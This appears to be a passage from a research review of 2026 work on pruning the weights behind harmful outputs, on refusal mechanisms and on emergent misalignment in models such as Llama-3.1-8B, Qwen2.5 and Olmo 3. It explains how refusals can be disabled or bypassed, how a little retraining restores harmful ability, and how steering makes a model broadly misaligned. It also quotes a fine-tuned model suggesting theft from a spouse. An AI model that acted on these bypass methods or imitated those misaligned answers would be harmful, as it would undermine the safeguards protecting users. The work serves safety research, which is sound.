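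The Qwen models don't fit the pattern. Pruning already reduces the harmfulness of pretrained Qwen2.5-14B by 93.5 per cent, so safety training could hardly increase the reduction. Orgad and colleagues point out that the pretrained Qwen models often refuse or give warnings, and suggest that their pretraining data contained examples of this. That is plausible, but the refusal rate before pruning can't be the whole explanation, because an early checkpoint of Olmo 3 refused or warned just as often (45 per cent), yet pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 46.4 per cent. The Qwen models differ in that their refusals rose sharply after pruning, while those of the Olmo checkpoint fell to 13 per cent.

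Pruning can make refusals more frequent without changing whatever produces them, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model continues harmfully 70 per cent of the time and refuses 30 per cent of the time. If pruning divides the ratio of harmful continuations to refusals by seven, the model will refuse 75 per cent of the time. In a model that has hardly learned to refuse, refusals start out too improbable to become common this way.

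Across models and budgets, larger reductions in harmfulness went with larger rises in refusal (correlation 0.656). Each model contributes several data points to that figure, so it is less precise than it looks. Still, it means a good result in this test may mostly reflect refusals. The stricter test, which also removed the weights behind refusals, covered only the chat models, so it is unknown whether Qwen's pretraining concentrated the weights behind harmful answers or only taught the models to refuse.

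Mistral-7B-Instruct's developer trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. In the stricter test, with refusals disabled, the reduction for this model fell from 65.5 to 12.2 per cent, whereas the reduction for Llama's chat model was still 82.3 per cent. This comparison supports safety training as the cause, although the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

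### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

A cleaner comparison follows one model, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, through the checkpoints of its training stages.

| Checkpoint | Opening supplied, 5 points lost | Refusals also disabled, 5 points lost | Refusals also disabled, 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | – | – |
| Midtraining | 46.4% | – | – |
| Long documents | 70.4% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
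| DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

When only the opening is supplied, separability improves at every training stage, and pruning first increases refusals at the long-document checkpoint. When refusals are disabled, most of the improvement in separability from supervised fine-tuning disappears. The DPO checkpoint keeps nearly all of its improvement if pruning is allowed to lower accuracy by up to 10 points.

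Orgad and colleagues interpret this as the result of two stages of training. The first adds a refusal gate, which stops the model from answering, but harmful answers still rely on weights that the model uses for other things. Pruning at this stage mainly strengthens the gate. Further training reorganises the model so that harmful answers depend on separate weights, and pruning can then impair the model's ability to produce them even without the gate.

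The size of the second step depends heavily on how much accuracy the model is allowed to lose. The DPO checkpoint answers only 44 per cent of the trivia questions correctly before any weights are removed, so a loss of 10 points is nearly a quarter of its accuracy. The April version of the study limited the loss to a tenth of each model's own accuracy, and the reductions for the last three checkpoints were 29.2, 36.6 and 29.3 per cent, which is hardly a step. For the DPO checkpoint, a tenth is 4.4 points. The later version allowed a loss of 5 points, and the checkpoint's reduction rose to 83.1 per cent, though the team may have changed other details as well. There does seem to be a real difference between the checkpoints, but removing the harmful answers after DPO still causes a moderate loss of accuracy.

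The separation could come from DPO's loss, which trains a model against bad answers as well as towards good ones, or from differences in the training data. The DPO checkpoint has had more safety training in total, in a different mixture. According to Ettinger and colleagues' published account of Olmo 3's training, safety prompts made up about 5 per cent of the data for supervised fine-tuning (110,000 of 2.15 million) and about 10 per cent of the data for DPO (27,000 of 260,000).

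In most pairs, the preferred answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. The rejected answers were not chosen for being harmful, and some could be clumsy refusals of dangerous requests. The developers built the supervised checkpoint from the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a fine-tuned model that had already trained on about 90,000 safety prompts. So exposure to refusals alone does not seem to produce the separation, but the DPO stage could have produced it simply by continuing the training.

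The reinforcement learning stage used general chat, mathematics and code. Orgad and colleagues note that it included no further refusal training. This fits the similar results before and after that stage at the larger budget. Oddly, Ettinger and colleagues report an overall safety score that barely changed across the three stages, from 89.5 to 89.9 and then 87.6, so if the separation is real, ordinary safety tests don't detect it.

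A proper test would train two copies of the supervised checkpoint for equally long, one with DPO and the other by imitating the preferred answers. A third copy, trained with DPO but no safety prompts, would show whether the subject of the data matters. Orgad and colleagues also call for a more controlled experiment, and say only that DPO may cause the separation. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) likewise describes its comparison of Olmo 2 checkpoints as observational evidence that can't isolate the effect of one training objective. That comparison measured how well a model recalls information from its prompt, and most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, with very little during DPO.

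Model size seems to matter as well as training. But when Orgad and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes, they only supplied the opening of each answer, so the difference may just reflect stronger refusals in the larger models. The team also says that harmful abilities overlap more in larger models, so changing one is more likely to affect them all. The curves for different sizes don't test this, because they compare harmful answers with trivia rather than comparing different kinds of harm.

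### What the pruned models can still do

A model that can no longer write malware instructions might also have lost its knowledge of what malware is. To check, the team gave the pruned models two further tasks: classifying requests as harmful or not, and explaining why a request was harmful without carrying it out. A judge model scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows the results before and after pruning for harmful answers.

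| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Calls harmful requests harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Calls benign requests harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refuses to classify requests | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |
| Refuses to explain the harm | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

On their own, both pruned models refused virtually every request for an explanation, and Qwen refused most requests for a classification. The team therefore supplied a neutral opening for the classifications and the first ten tokens of a suitable answer for the explanations. The scores in the second, third and fourth rows were measured with these openings. The models could then still recognise and explain harm, so they had kept the knowledge but were refusing too readily to use it.

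In the April version, Orgad and colleagues wrote that the pruned models kept "nearly full" performance on these tasks. That overstates how well Llama did at classification. The pruned Llama still caught every harmful request, but partly because it had become more likely to label any request harmful. If one request in 100 were harmful, the original Llama would be right about a third of the time when it flagged a request. The pruned model would be right about 3 per cent of the time, which would make it useless as a filter.

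The damage to Qwen's explanations is also larger than it first appears. Pruning Qwen specifically to impair its explanations lowered the score to 3.7, hardly below the 3.9 it received after pruning for harmful answers. The measurements differ slightly, since only the one after pruning for harmful answers used a supplied opening. The explanations also stayed more coherent after that pruning. Even so, it's hard to argue that the weights it removed matter little for explaining harm.

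The method may also account for some of the contrast between writing and recognising harmful content. It protects the weights that matter most for following ordinary instructions, and an explanation of why fraud is wrong resembles an ordinary answer much more than a guide to fraud does.

Removing each of two abilities without losing the other helps to show that they are distinct, and the evidence for this is strongest for refusal. Removing the refusal weights from Llama cut its refusals from 85 per cent to between 6 and 11 per cent, depending on the set, but it could still give fluent harmful answers. The study reports a double dissociation, because removing the harmful-response weights instead reduced harmful answers and left refusal intact.

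The evidence on recognition is less consistent. In Llama, the team could not remove the ability to classify requests without a collapse in trivia accuracy and coherence. Pruning did disrupt classification in Qwen, but the pruned model answered "no" to practically every request, harmful or benign, so it may have lost the ability to say "yes" rather than the ability to recognise harm. It still refused 81 per cent of harmful requests and explained them well (4.5 out of 5). Pruning the weights behind Llama's explanations made all its answers on harmful subjects incoherent, including harmful answers.

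The sets of weights behind the different abilities overlap little, with Jaccard indices below 0.033, though far more than random sets of this size would. Orgad and colleagues caution that abilities whose weights barely overlap can still depend on each other indirectly, as when pruning the weights behind Qwen's explanations made it more likely to give harmful answers.

Research on activations independently supports the distinction between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. *HARC* (2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they diverge most in the late layers. It proposes that some jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction, whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful.

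### Few weights, spread over many layers

A behaviour can depend on a small number of weights that are spread across the model. If refusal acts as a gate at a single point in the computation, removing the weights in a short run of blocks should disable it. The team tested this for refusals and for harmful answers.

To test whether a behaviour was localised, the researchers pruned only those weights, out of all the ones selected across the model, that fell within a range of consecutive blocks. A range succeeded if pruning it brought the harmfulness score within 0.05 of the score from pruning all the selected weights. They tried each half of the model first. If one half succeeded, they kept dividing it, then trimmed the surviving range one block at a time. If neither half succeeded, they slid a window half the length of the model across all the blocks. They decided in advance to call a behaviour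 localised only if a quarter of the blocks or fewer was enough.

Refusals easily met this standard. The table's scores for harmful answers were measured with refusals disabled, so a low score means that pruning worked.

| Model | Blocks sufficient to remove refusals | All harmful-response weights pruned | First half only | Second half only | Best window of half the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
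| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 32 (16%) | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 of 48 (12%) | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7 of 64 (11%) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Llama was the only model in which pruning a window of blocks reduced harmful answers enough to meet the cut-off, and that window covered half the model. Pruning the best eight-block window within it lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.61. The ability to give harmful answers still isn't spread evenly. In Llama, pruning the first half missed the cut-off by 0.01, while pruning the second half had no effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, pruning either half had little effect, but pruning a window across the middle had a considerable effect. The important blocks may lie on both sides of the midpoint, or each half may compensate for the loss of the other.

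These results count against the simplest version of Orgad's suggestion that the removed weights form a bottleneck. If pruning cut a single step in the computation, the search should have found that step within a few blocks. There could still be a bottleneck at each of many layers, with information passing through few weights at each one.

The comparison with refusals is less even than it looks in the table, because for refusals the team used the larger of its two sets of weights, which covers a few per cent of the model. If that set is spread fairly evenly, five blocks of Llama contain hundreds of times as many refusal weights as there are harmful-response weights in the whole model. So the search shows that many weights in a small region control refusals, while a few weights scattered over a large region control harmful answers. Repeating the search with the smaller set of refusal weights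 would show whether a few weights in a small region are enough to control refusals.

### What returns after retraining, and why refusals are brittle

If pruning left most of the knowledge behind harmful answers intact, a little retraining should bring some of those answers back. Orgad and colleagues retrained the pruned models on a small number of harmful examples, and the models regained part of their ability to give harmful answers. Any knowledge that reappeared on subjects the examples didn't cover must already have been in the remaining weights.

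The recovery was incomplete. A second judge model rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, from 1 to 10. Unpruned models with the same retraining had a median of 9, while the pruned models gave many more answers rated 4 or below. These low-rated answers often had the layout and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable detail. One pruned model, asked for a poem in praise of a genocide, condemned the genocide instead. StrongREJECT often scored such answers nearly as high as answers that were actually harmful, so its scores probably exaggerate how much ability returned. It is unclear from the experiment whether longer retraining would restore the rest.

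This explains brittleness more specifically than the observation that refusals depend on few weights. A jailbreak or a little fine-tuning only has to get past the refusals, because the ability to produce harmful answers is still there. The Olmo 3 results show that safety training did little to weaken that ability. With refusals disabled and no other pruning, the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning scored 0.60, 0.64 and 0.62 for harmfulness. DPO may have made the ability easier to prune, but the model is just as capable of writing harmful answers until someone prunes it.

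The concentration of harmful-response weights therefore doesn't explain why refusals fail. The supervised checkpoint, whose harmful answers were still entangled with its other abilities, was no safer once its refusals were gone. A developer can try to make refusals harder to bypass, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do by spreading them over more neurons, but the model can still produce harmful answers if an attacker succeeds.

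## Whether the same weights explain broad misalignment (April to August 2026)

The pruning results suggested an explanation for emergent misalignment. If malware, hate speech and other kinds of harm depend on the same few weights, training a model to produce one kind might make it produce the others too. Orgad and colleagues proposed this in their April 2026 abstract, where they wrote that the "compression" of harmful abilities into a compact set of weights "explains emergent misalignment". Another version of the abstract, listed by the ICLR 2026 conference under the title *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, contains the same claim in nearly the same words. In the April discussion section, they called emergent misalignment a direct consequence of the compression.

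The later version's abstract claims only that a sparse set of weights contributes to emergent misalignment and that different fine-tuning subjects share much of this set. It no longer says that compression explains emergent misalignment. The introduction calls emergent misalignment a distinct failure of alignment. The revision dates from May 2026 or later, because one of its tests uses a judge model with that month in its name. ICML 2026 still lists the study with the April abstract, so readers may see the stronger claim first.

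### What the April hypothesis predicts

The hypothesis is true only if different kinds of harmful answer depend on a shared set of weights, narrow fine-tuning engages that set, and engaging it makes the model behave badly on other subjects. The transfer between kinds of harm supports only the first of these conditions.

"Engages" could mean that fine-tuning changes the harmful-response weights or that it makes the model use them more. The first meaning is hard to reconcile with Turner and colleagues' smallest model organism, in which a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix caused broad misalignment. The harmful-response weights are scattered over many layers, so the adapter left nearly all of them unchanged. But it could have shifted the activations so that later layers used those weights more. If so, removing the weights before fine-tuning should prevent or at least reduce broad misalignment.

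Some earlier findings already fitted poorly with compression as the cause. Turner and colleagues produced misalignment in models with 0.5 billion weights, but Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Safety training is supposed to produce the compression, yet the helpful-only GPT-4o, which had not been trained to refuse requests, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Nobody measured compression in those misaligned models, so these findings are only suggestive.

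### Pruning before fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues tested the link with the datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Each has 6,000 examples, of which the team used 5,000 for fine-tuning and kept 1,000 for finding weights. The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the 5,000 examples from one dataset.
2. Have this copy answer the 1,000 remaining questions.
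3. Use its answers to score the weights, leave out those that matter most for ordinary answers, and set the selected weights to zero in the original model.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on 5,000 examples, from the same dataset or another one, and test it for emergent misalignment.

The weights selected this way can be called bad-advice weights, to distinguish them from the harmful-response weights, which the team had found using answers to openly harmful requests. The team used the same importance score to find both sets.

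The team asked the models the eight original questions in two formats and scored the answers for alignment and coherence in the usual way. To count as misaligned, an answer also had to be unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. They checked this by asking a model to reply with 1 if the answer was related to the subject and 0 if it wasn't, then comparing the probabilities of the two digits. This rule excludes, for instance, an answer in which a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommends a risky investment to a user who wants to make money quickly.

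Pruning the bad-advice weights reduced emergent misalignment. In one example, a user told a Qwen2.5-14B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice that she was fed up with her husband. Without pruning, the model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, and the judge scored the answer 0.07 out of 100 for alignment. The pruned model suggested couples therapy, and its answer scored 89.77.

Some answers improved less. After fine-tuning on financial advice, the unpruned model told a bored user to try street racing at night, which scored 1.36. The pruned model told the user to "think big" and daydream about radical changes, which scored 64.25. Neither this answer nor the one about therapy counts as misaligned, because both scored above the alignment cut-off of 30. So a lower misalignment rate doesn't mean that the pruned models' answers are as good as those of a model without the harmful fine-tuning.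 The test is also limited, because Domingues and colleagues found that its eight questions are a poor guide to which behaviours have changed and miss deception most often.

### Whether the weights are shared between subjects

To test for transfer, the team pruned the weights selected using one dataset, then fine-tuned the model on another. The three datasets give six such pairings per model. In most cases, pruning again reduced emergent misalignment. For example, pruning weights found with bad medical advice could limit the spread of misalignment from reckless sports advice. This is evidence that the weights do more than support bad answers about one subject.

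In all three models, the sets of weights selected from different bad-advice datasets also overlapped more with each other, by average Jaccard index, than with weights selected for answering trivia questions. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for harmful answers, because trivia answers also differ from advice in form. Weights selected from the good-advice versions of the same datasets would be a better baseline. If these overlapped with the bad-advice weights as much as the bad-advice sets overlapped with each other, the shared weights might support giving advice in general, not bad advice specifically.

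The three datasets are also unusually similar because GPT-4o wrote all of them using the same recipe, and Li and colleagues' experiments showed how much a dataset's format matters. Transfer among three sets of advice is therefore weaker evidence for a general mechanism than transfer from advice to code would be.

Orgad and colleagues left out the insecure-code dataset because they worked mainly with general-purpose models. Turner and colleagues had found that, among Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions built for coding. However, Drake and Eberstadt found that insecure code also caused emergent misalignment in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, often enough to test whether the bad-advice weights also matter when the training data is code.

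### Pruned models still learn the bad advice

Pruning could have reduced emergent misalignment simply by preventing the model from learning to give bad medical advice, which would have left it with nothing to generalise.

The team tested this on the 1,000 questions they had used to select the weights, where pruning should do most to prevent learning. They compared the original model, a model fine-tuned without pruning, and a pruned model fine-tuned on the same subject. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour in the training data, such as giving bad medical advice. The team averaged the scores over all the questions and three runs.

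The original models scored at most 0.54. Fine-tuning raised the score to nearly the same high level whether or not the team had pruned the model first. The pruned models had therefore learned the narrow behaviour about as well as the unpruned ones, but pruning reduced its spread to other subjects.

This is strong evidence for cases where the weights and the fine-tuning data come from the same subject. It doesn't directly cover the transfer experiments, where a model pruned with medical advice might in principle learn sports advice less well. That seems unlikely, since pruning had so little effect on learning even when the subjects matched.

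To confine a model's bad advice to medicine, Soligo and Turner had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects throughout training. The pruning experiment instead removes weights before fine-tuning and leaves the training objective unchanged. Pruning seems to change which solution training finds, though it only reduces the spread of misalignment in some cases and does not always eliminate it.

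The two-weight example of the optimisation account shows how this could happen. In that example, the shared weight had three times as much effect on medicine as the specific one, and badness elsewhere rose to 0.9. Suppose that pruning cuts the connections through which the shared weight works, leaving it with half as much effect as the specific one. Training can still raise badness on medicine to 1, but the smallest solution now relies mostly on the specific weight, and badness elsewhere reaches only 0.2. If pruning works this way, the bad-advice weights would be part of what makes the broad solution easy to learn. The team didn't measure whether pruning made that solution less efficient, so this is only a possible mechanism.

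### Random weights and the cost to coding

The team repeated the control with random weights of similar size. Removing these did not reduce emergent misalignment, so the effect depends on which weights are removed.

Pruning the bad-advice weights mostly preserved general ability. But when Orgad and colleagues used the sports dataset to select which weights to prune from Qwen2.5-14B, the model's scores on coding tests dropped significantly. They suggest that this may be an artefact of the settings they chose.

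The settings make that plausible. The table gives two percentages for each set of weights. The first is the share of the model's weights that the team considered removing because they matter most for the behaviour, and the second is the share it protected because they matter most for ordinary answers.

| Model | Harmful answers | Medical advice | Sports advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
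| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.1 | 0.004 / 0.07 | 0.004 / 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.001 / 0.01 | 0.002 / 0.01 | 0.002 / 0.005 | 0.001 / 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0007 / 0.007 | 0.001 / 0.01 | 0.001 / 0.005 | 0.001 / 0.005 |

For sports advice, Qwen2.5-14B had two fifths as many candidate weights as protected weights, twice the proportion in any other condition. For medical advice, the same model had just as many candidates but twice as many protected weights. The coding loss may come from protecting too few weights rather than from any connection between reckless sports advice and programming. The protected weights were also chosen using Alpaca, which may not cover coding well. Repeating the sports experiment with stronger protection would show whether weak protection caused the loss.

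### Removing the harmful-response weights instead

These results don't test the April hypothesis directly, because they all concern weights selected using bad advice. The April abstract cites the finding that pruning "harm generation weights in a narrow domain" substantially reduced emergent misalignment. But those weights were also selected using bad advice, whereas the evidence for compression came from weights selected using harmful responses. The argument therefore relied on the assumption that the two sets were the same or closely related.

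For the later version, Orgad and colleagues tested that assumption. They pruned the harmful-response weights from the original models, fine-tuned the pruned models on each of the three bad-advice datasets, and measured emergent misalignment as before. Pruning these weights reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning the bad-advice weights did. The reduction should have been consistent if bad advice spreads by engaging the harmful-response weights.

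This is the most important result for the hypothesis, and it counts heavily against it, because the models could become broadly misaligned without the weights whose compression was supposed to explain that misalignment. Orgad and colleagues conclude that harmful compliance and emergent misalignment seem to be distinct phenomena. They note that this agrees with Betley and colleagues' experiments, in which a model trained to comply with harmful requests showed little of the insecure-code model's malicious behaviour. Betley and colleagues compared how models behaved, while Orgad and colleagues pruned weights, and agreement between such different methods strengthens the conclusion.

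The result also helps to show what the harmful-response weights do. The pruned models were reluctant to answer harmless questions about money, which suggested that the weights support answers on subjects where a model has learned to refuse, rather than harmful content as such. Models don't normally refuse to answer someone who is bored or unhappy in a marriage, so if this interpretation is right, a misaligned answer to such a person shouldn't depend on these weights.

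### Differences that could weaken the comparison

Fine-tuning might have restored the ability to give harmful answers that pruning removed. In the earlier experiments, retraining on only 30 harmful examples partly restored harmful answers, and 5,000 examples of bad advice give a pruned model far more opportunity to recover. But models without the bad-advice weights were fine-tuned just as much and still showed less emergent misalignment, so recovery can explain the difference only if the harmful-response weights are easier to replace than the bad-advice weights. Measuring harmful compliance again after the bad-advice fine-tuning would show whether the ability had come back.

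In six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the team also considered more bad-advice weights than harmful-response weights for removal, up to two and a half times as many. In the Qwen models, they protected fewer weights when they used sports or financial advice. Removing more of the relevant weights could have a larger effect, even though removing random weights does nothing. The fairest comparisons are with sports and financial advice in Llama, where the settings were the same as for harmful responses.

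The text used to select the bad-advice weights was also closer to the test. It consisted of bad answers to harmless questions, which is what the test looks for. The harmful-response weights were selected using compliant answers to openly harmful requests, and many of those answers were long sets of instructions. A model that had already learned the bad advice wrote the answers used to select the bad-advice weights, so those answers can reveal which weights the later fine-tuning is likely to rely on. The answers used to select the harmful-response weights came from a model with weakened refusals and no training on bad advice.

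Selecting the harmful-response weights from short harmful answers, and selecting as many as in the bad-advice set, would remove much of this difference. So would a comparison with weights selected from good advice. If removing the good-advice weights also reduced emergent misalignment, the bad-advice weights might matter because fine-tuning needs them to generalize any lesson, harmful or not, from one kind of advice to other questions. The control with random weights can't rule out this explanation.

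These differences make it hard to say how much more the bad-advice weights matter. They are a weaker reason to discount the evidence against the April hypothesis, which predicts that removing the harmful-response weights has a consistent effect, regardless of the effect of removing another set.

### What remains of the link

The occasional reductions could mean that the bad-advice and harmful-response sets are partly connected. They might share some weights, or different weights might feed into a common later step. In the later version, Orgad and colleagues compare the bad-advice sets with each other and with trivia weights, but comparing them with the harmful-response set would be most useful here. Even that couldn't show how much the two work together, since abilities can depend on each other when their weights barely overlap.

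A complete double dissociation would also require that pruning the bad-advice weights reduce emergent misalignment but leave harmful compliance intact. If it reduced both, the bad-advice weights might belong to a more general mechanism that includes the harmful-response weights as one part. Pruning the two sets could still have different effects, since damage to one part of a mechanism need not disable the rest.

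In April, Orgad and colleagues suggested that compression in the weights provided a structural basis for the persona features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The later control makes the harmful-response weights an unlikely basis for those features, but the bad-advice weights might still support them. A direct test would be to prune the bad-advice weights and check whether fine-tuning on bad advice still activates a malicious persona, or whether steering towards that persona still produces misaligned answers.

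On any of these accounts, the bad-advice weights must already matter in the original model, because the team removed them before the harmful fine-tuning began. Without them, fine-tuning on bad advice can still teach the model to give bad advice, but the misalignment spreads less. Broad misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on something the model learned earlier, even if that isn't the mechanism behind answers to harmful requests.

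## A persona structure present before fine-tuning (July 2026)

If broad misalignment depends on something a model learned before the harmful fine-tuning, researchers should be able to find it in the original model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the three models that Orgad and colleagues pruned. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had computed their misalignment direction from an already misaligned model, so the fine-tuning could have created that direction. Nadaf instead computed a persona subspace from the original model and saved it before fine-tuning any copies. All of Nadaf's evidence comes from this one 14-billion-weight model.

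### One answer behind two descriptions of the speaker

The model first answers an ordinary question under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then feeds the same answer through the model twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as a reckless and harmful adviser, and once after one that describes a careful and helpful adviser. Every token of the answer is identical, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. For each question and layer, the difference is

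$$\delta=\bar h^{\,\text{reckless}}-\bar h^{\,\text{careful}}$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average activation over the tokens of the answer.

Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) at 24 middle layers, which gives 288 differences per subject. The four lines that best summarise these differences form the subject's persona subspace. The overlap between the subspaces of subjects $A$ and $B$ is

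$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_j$$

where the $\theta_j$ are the four angles between them. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Over the six pairs of subjects the average was 0.513, which is 657 times the value for random subspaces.

That multiple is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the overlap between subjects was even higher, at 0.801, when Nadaf varied the style of writing instead of the speaker, for example from formal to casual. Any contrast that works the same way in every subject will produce a high overlap, whether or not it involves personas. The persona instructions also shared a sentence frame, which may have raised their overlap.

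The persona subspace is mostly distinct from the style subspace, at least as these instructions define them. Nadaf combined the four subjects into one eight-line core for personas and another for style, and found that about 82 per cent of the persona core lay outside the style core. The 18 per cent overlap is far more than expected by chance, perhaps because a reckless adviser also writes a little differently.

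Drake and Eberstadt found much less sharing between the same four subjects in Qwen2.5-32B. They computed each direction from the misaligned answers of a fine-tuned model. Activations vary far more along some lines than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the directions for code and medicine had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. For finance and sport, the correction lowered the cosine from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf's comparison with random subspaces has no such correction, so it probably overstates how much the subjects share. Both results could also be right if the model represents reckless advisers similarly in every subject but each kind of fine-tuning draws on a different part of that representation.

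Nadaf's method shows that the structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not whether it came from pretraining or from the later training that made the model an assistant. Evidence from the larger model favours an earlier origin. Drake and Eberstadt detected their persona direction in the base model with a classifier that scored about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They don't attribute the direction to pretraining alone, because modern pretraining data may include text written by aligned models.

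### The first step of training

On the persona account, a bad answer is evidence about who is speaking. Training on insecure code should therefore push a model towards misalignment more strongly when the user hasn't asked for flaws than when the user wants them for teaching. Nadaf tested whether this difference was already present in the first update.

The test used 195 pairs of ready-made answers to 75 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. The margin $M$ is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The effect of the first update on the margin is approximately proportional to

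$$R=\nabla M\cdot u,\qquad u=-\operatorname{sign}(\nabla\mathcal L)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss on a batch of training examples and $u$ is the first step that Adam, a standard training algorithm, would take. In that step every weight moves by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. If $R$ is positive, the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

Insecure code pushed harder towards misalignment than the teaching version on 69 per cent of the prompts. A difference this consistent would almost never arise by chance, but its size was small. The table shows the average cosine between the first step and the direction that raises the margin fastest.

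| Training data | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code, requested for teaching | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary helpful chat | 0.0235 |

Ordinary chat pushed towards misalignment more than insecure code did, so a high value of $R$ doesn't identify harmful data. Only the comparison between the two versions of the same code gives any evidence about intent.

The first step also predicted fairly well which prompts' margins would rise most over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of about 0.79. However, the first step on one version of the code predicted the effects of training on the other version nearly as well, so most of the prediction must come from how easily each prompt's margin moves, regardless of the training data.

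The models that Nadaf trained on code gave answers judged misaligned only 1.8 to 8.0 per cent of the time, and the rates neither followed the expected order nor differed clearly between insecure code and the teaching version. Betley and colleagues had found a clear difference between the two in GPT-4o. There is no evidence that the slight difference in the first step grows into a difference in behaviour in this smaller model.

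Nadaf takes the early effect as support for the persona account over one in which misalignment accumulates as a side effect of training, but an immediate effect doesn't favour either account. In the two-weight example of the optimisation account, the shared weight moves three times as fast as the specific one from the first step. The gap between the two versions of the code is better evidence for the persona account, but the wording of the requests could also change the gradient for reasons unrelated to the speaker's intentions.

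Nadaf's measurement also fits the optimisation account well. Nadaf took eight directions along which the weights of three published misaligned models had changed, moved the original model's weights along them, and measured how far its token probabilities shifted. The model was about seven times as sensitive to these directions as to random ones, which agrees with Soligo and Turner's finding that the general solution has an unusually strong effect on the model's output. A weak response might have meant that broad misalignment is easy to learn because it disturbs little else.

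### Removing the subspace and adding it

For the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48:

$$h\leftarrow h-QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are unit vectors along the subspace's lines, at most four per layer. This operation, called projection, sets the activation's components along those lines to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Nadaf applied it to every token throughout training and switched it off before testing the model. The table compares it with other interventions on the same subspace.

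| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control | Bad advice on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | – | 90.2% |
| Removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.5% (random subspace) | 0.0% |
| Removed from activations after training | 17.7% | 28.2% (random subspace) | – |
| Blocked in the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% (no block) | 81.9% |
| Only this part of the gradient kept | 11.5% | 26.7% (no block) | 50.7% |

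Removing the subspace during training prevented broad misalignment completely, and the answers stayed coherent. The result also held for reckless sports advice, where misalignment fell from 25.9 to 0.0 per cent, and after a second pass through the financial data. The persona subspace overlaps considerably with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, so Nadaf repeated the experiment without the shared part and found that misalignment was still zero.

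The random control is weaker than the match in the table suggests. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space contain very little of a typical activation, while the persona subspace contains much more. Removing any four directions that the model uses heavily might have had some effect, and Nadaf did not test this.

More seriously, the model also stopped giving bad financial advice. Nadaf had decided in advance that this narrow behaviour should fall by no more than 5 percentage points, and it fell by 90. A model that hasn't learned the narrow behaviour has nothing to generalise, so this result doesn't show that broad misalignment was removed selectively. The fall may be because a reckless financial adviser is itself an example of the persona, or because the model lost the ability to represent any bad character during training.

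Nadaf's measure of the narrow behaviour makes the reason harder to find. An answer about finance counted as bad advice if its alignment score was below 50, and an answer on another subject counted as misaligned if its score was below 30. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will therefore reduce both figures. A separate score for the narrow behaviour, like the one Orgad and colleagues used, would have avoided this problem.

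In the reverse experiment, Nadaf steered the original model, without fine-tuning it, along the leading line of the subspace at each of the three layers. Adding a vector 20 per cent as large as a typical activation made 5.6 per cent of answers misaligned. The share rose to 19.8 per cent with a vector of 25 per cent and to 45.4 per cent with one of 30 per cent, where 98 per cent of answers were still coherent. Random vectors of the same sizes produced no misaligned answers. At 50 per cent, the model mostly wrote nonsense.

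The highest rate exceeds the fine-tuned model's, so adding the direction is enough to cause broad misalignment. This is less surprising than the effect of removing the subspace. The direction came from instructions describing a harmful adviser, so adding it may be much like giving the model such an instruction.

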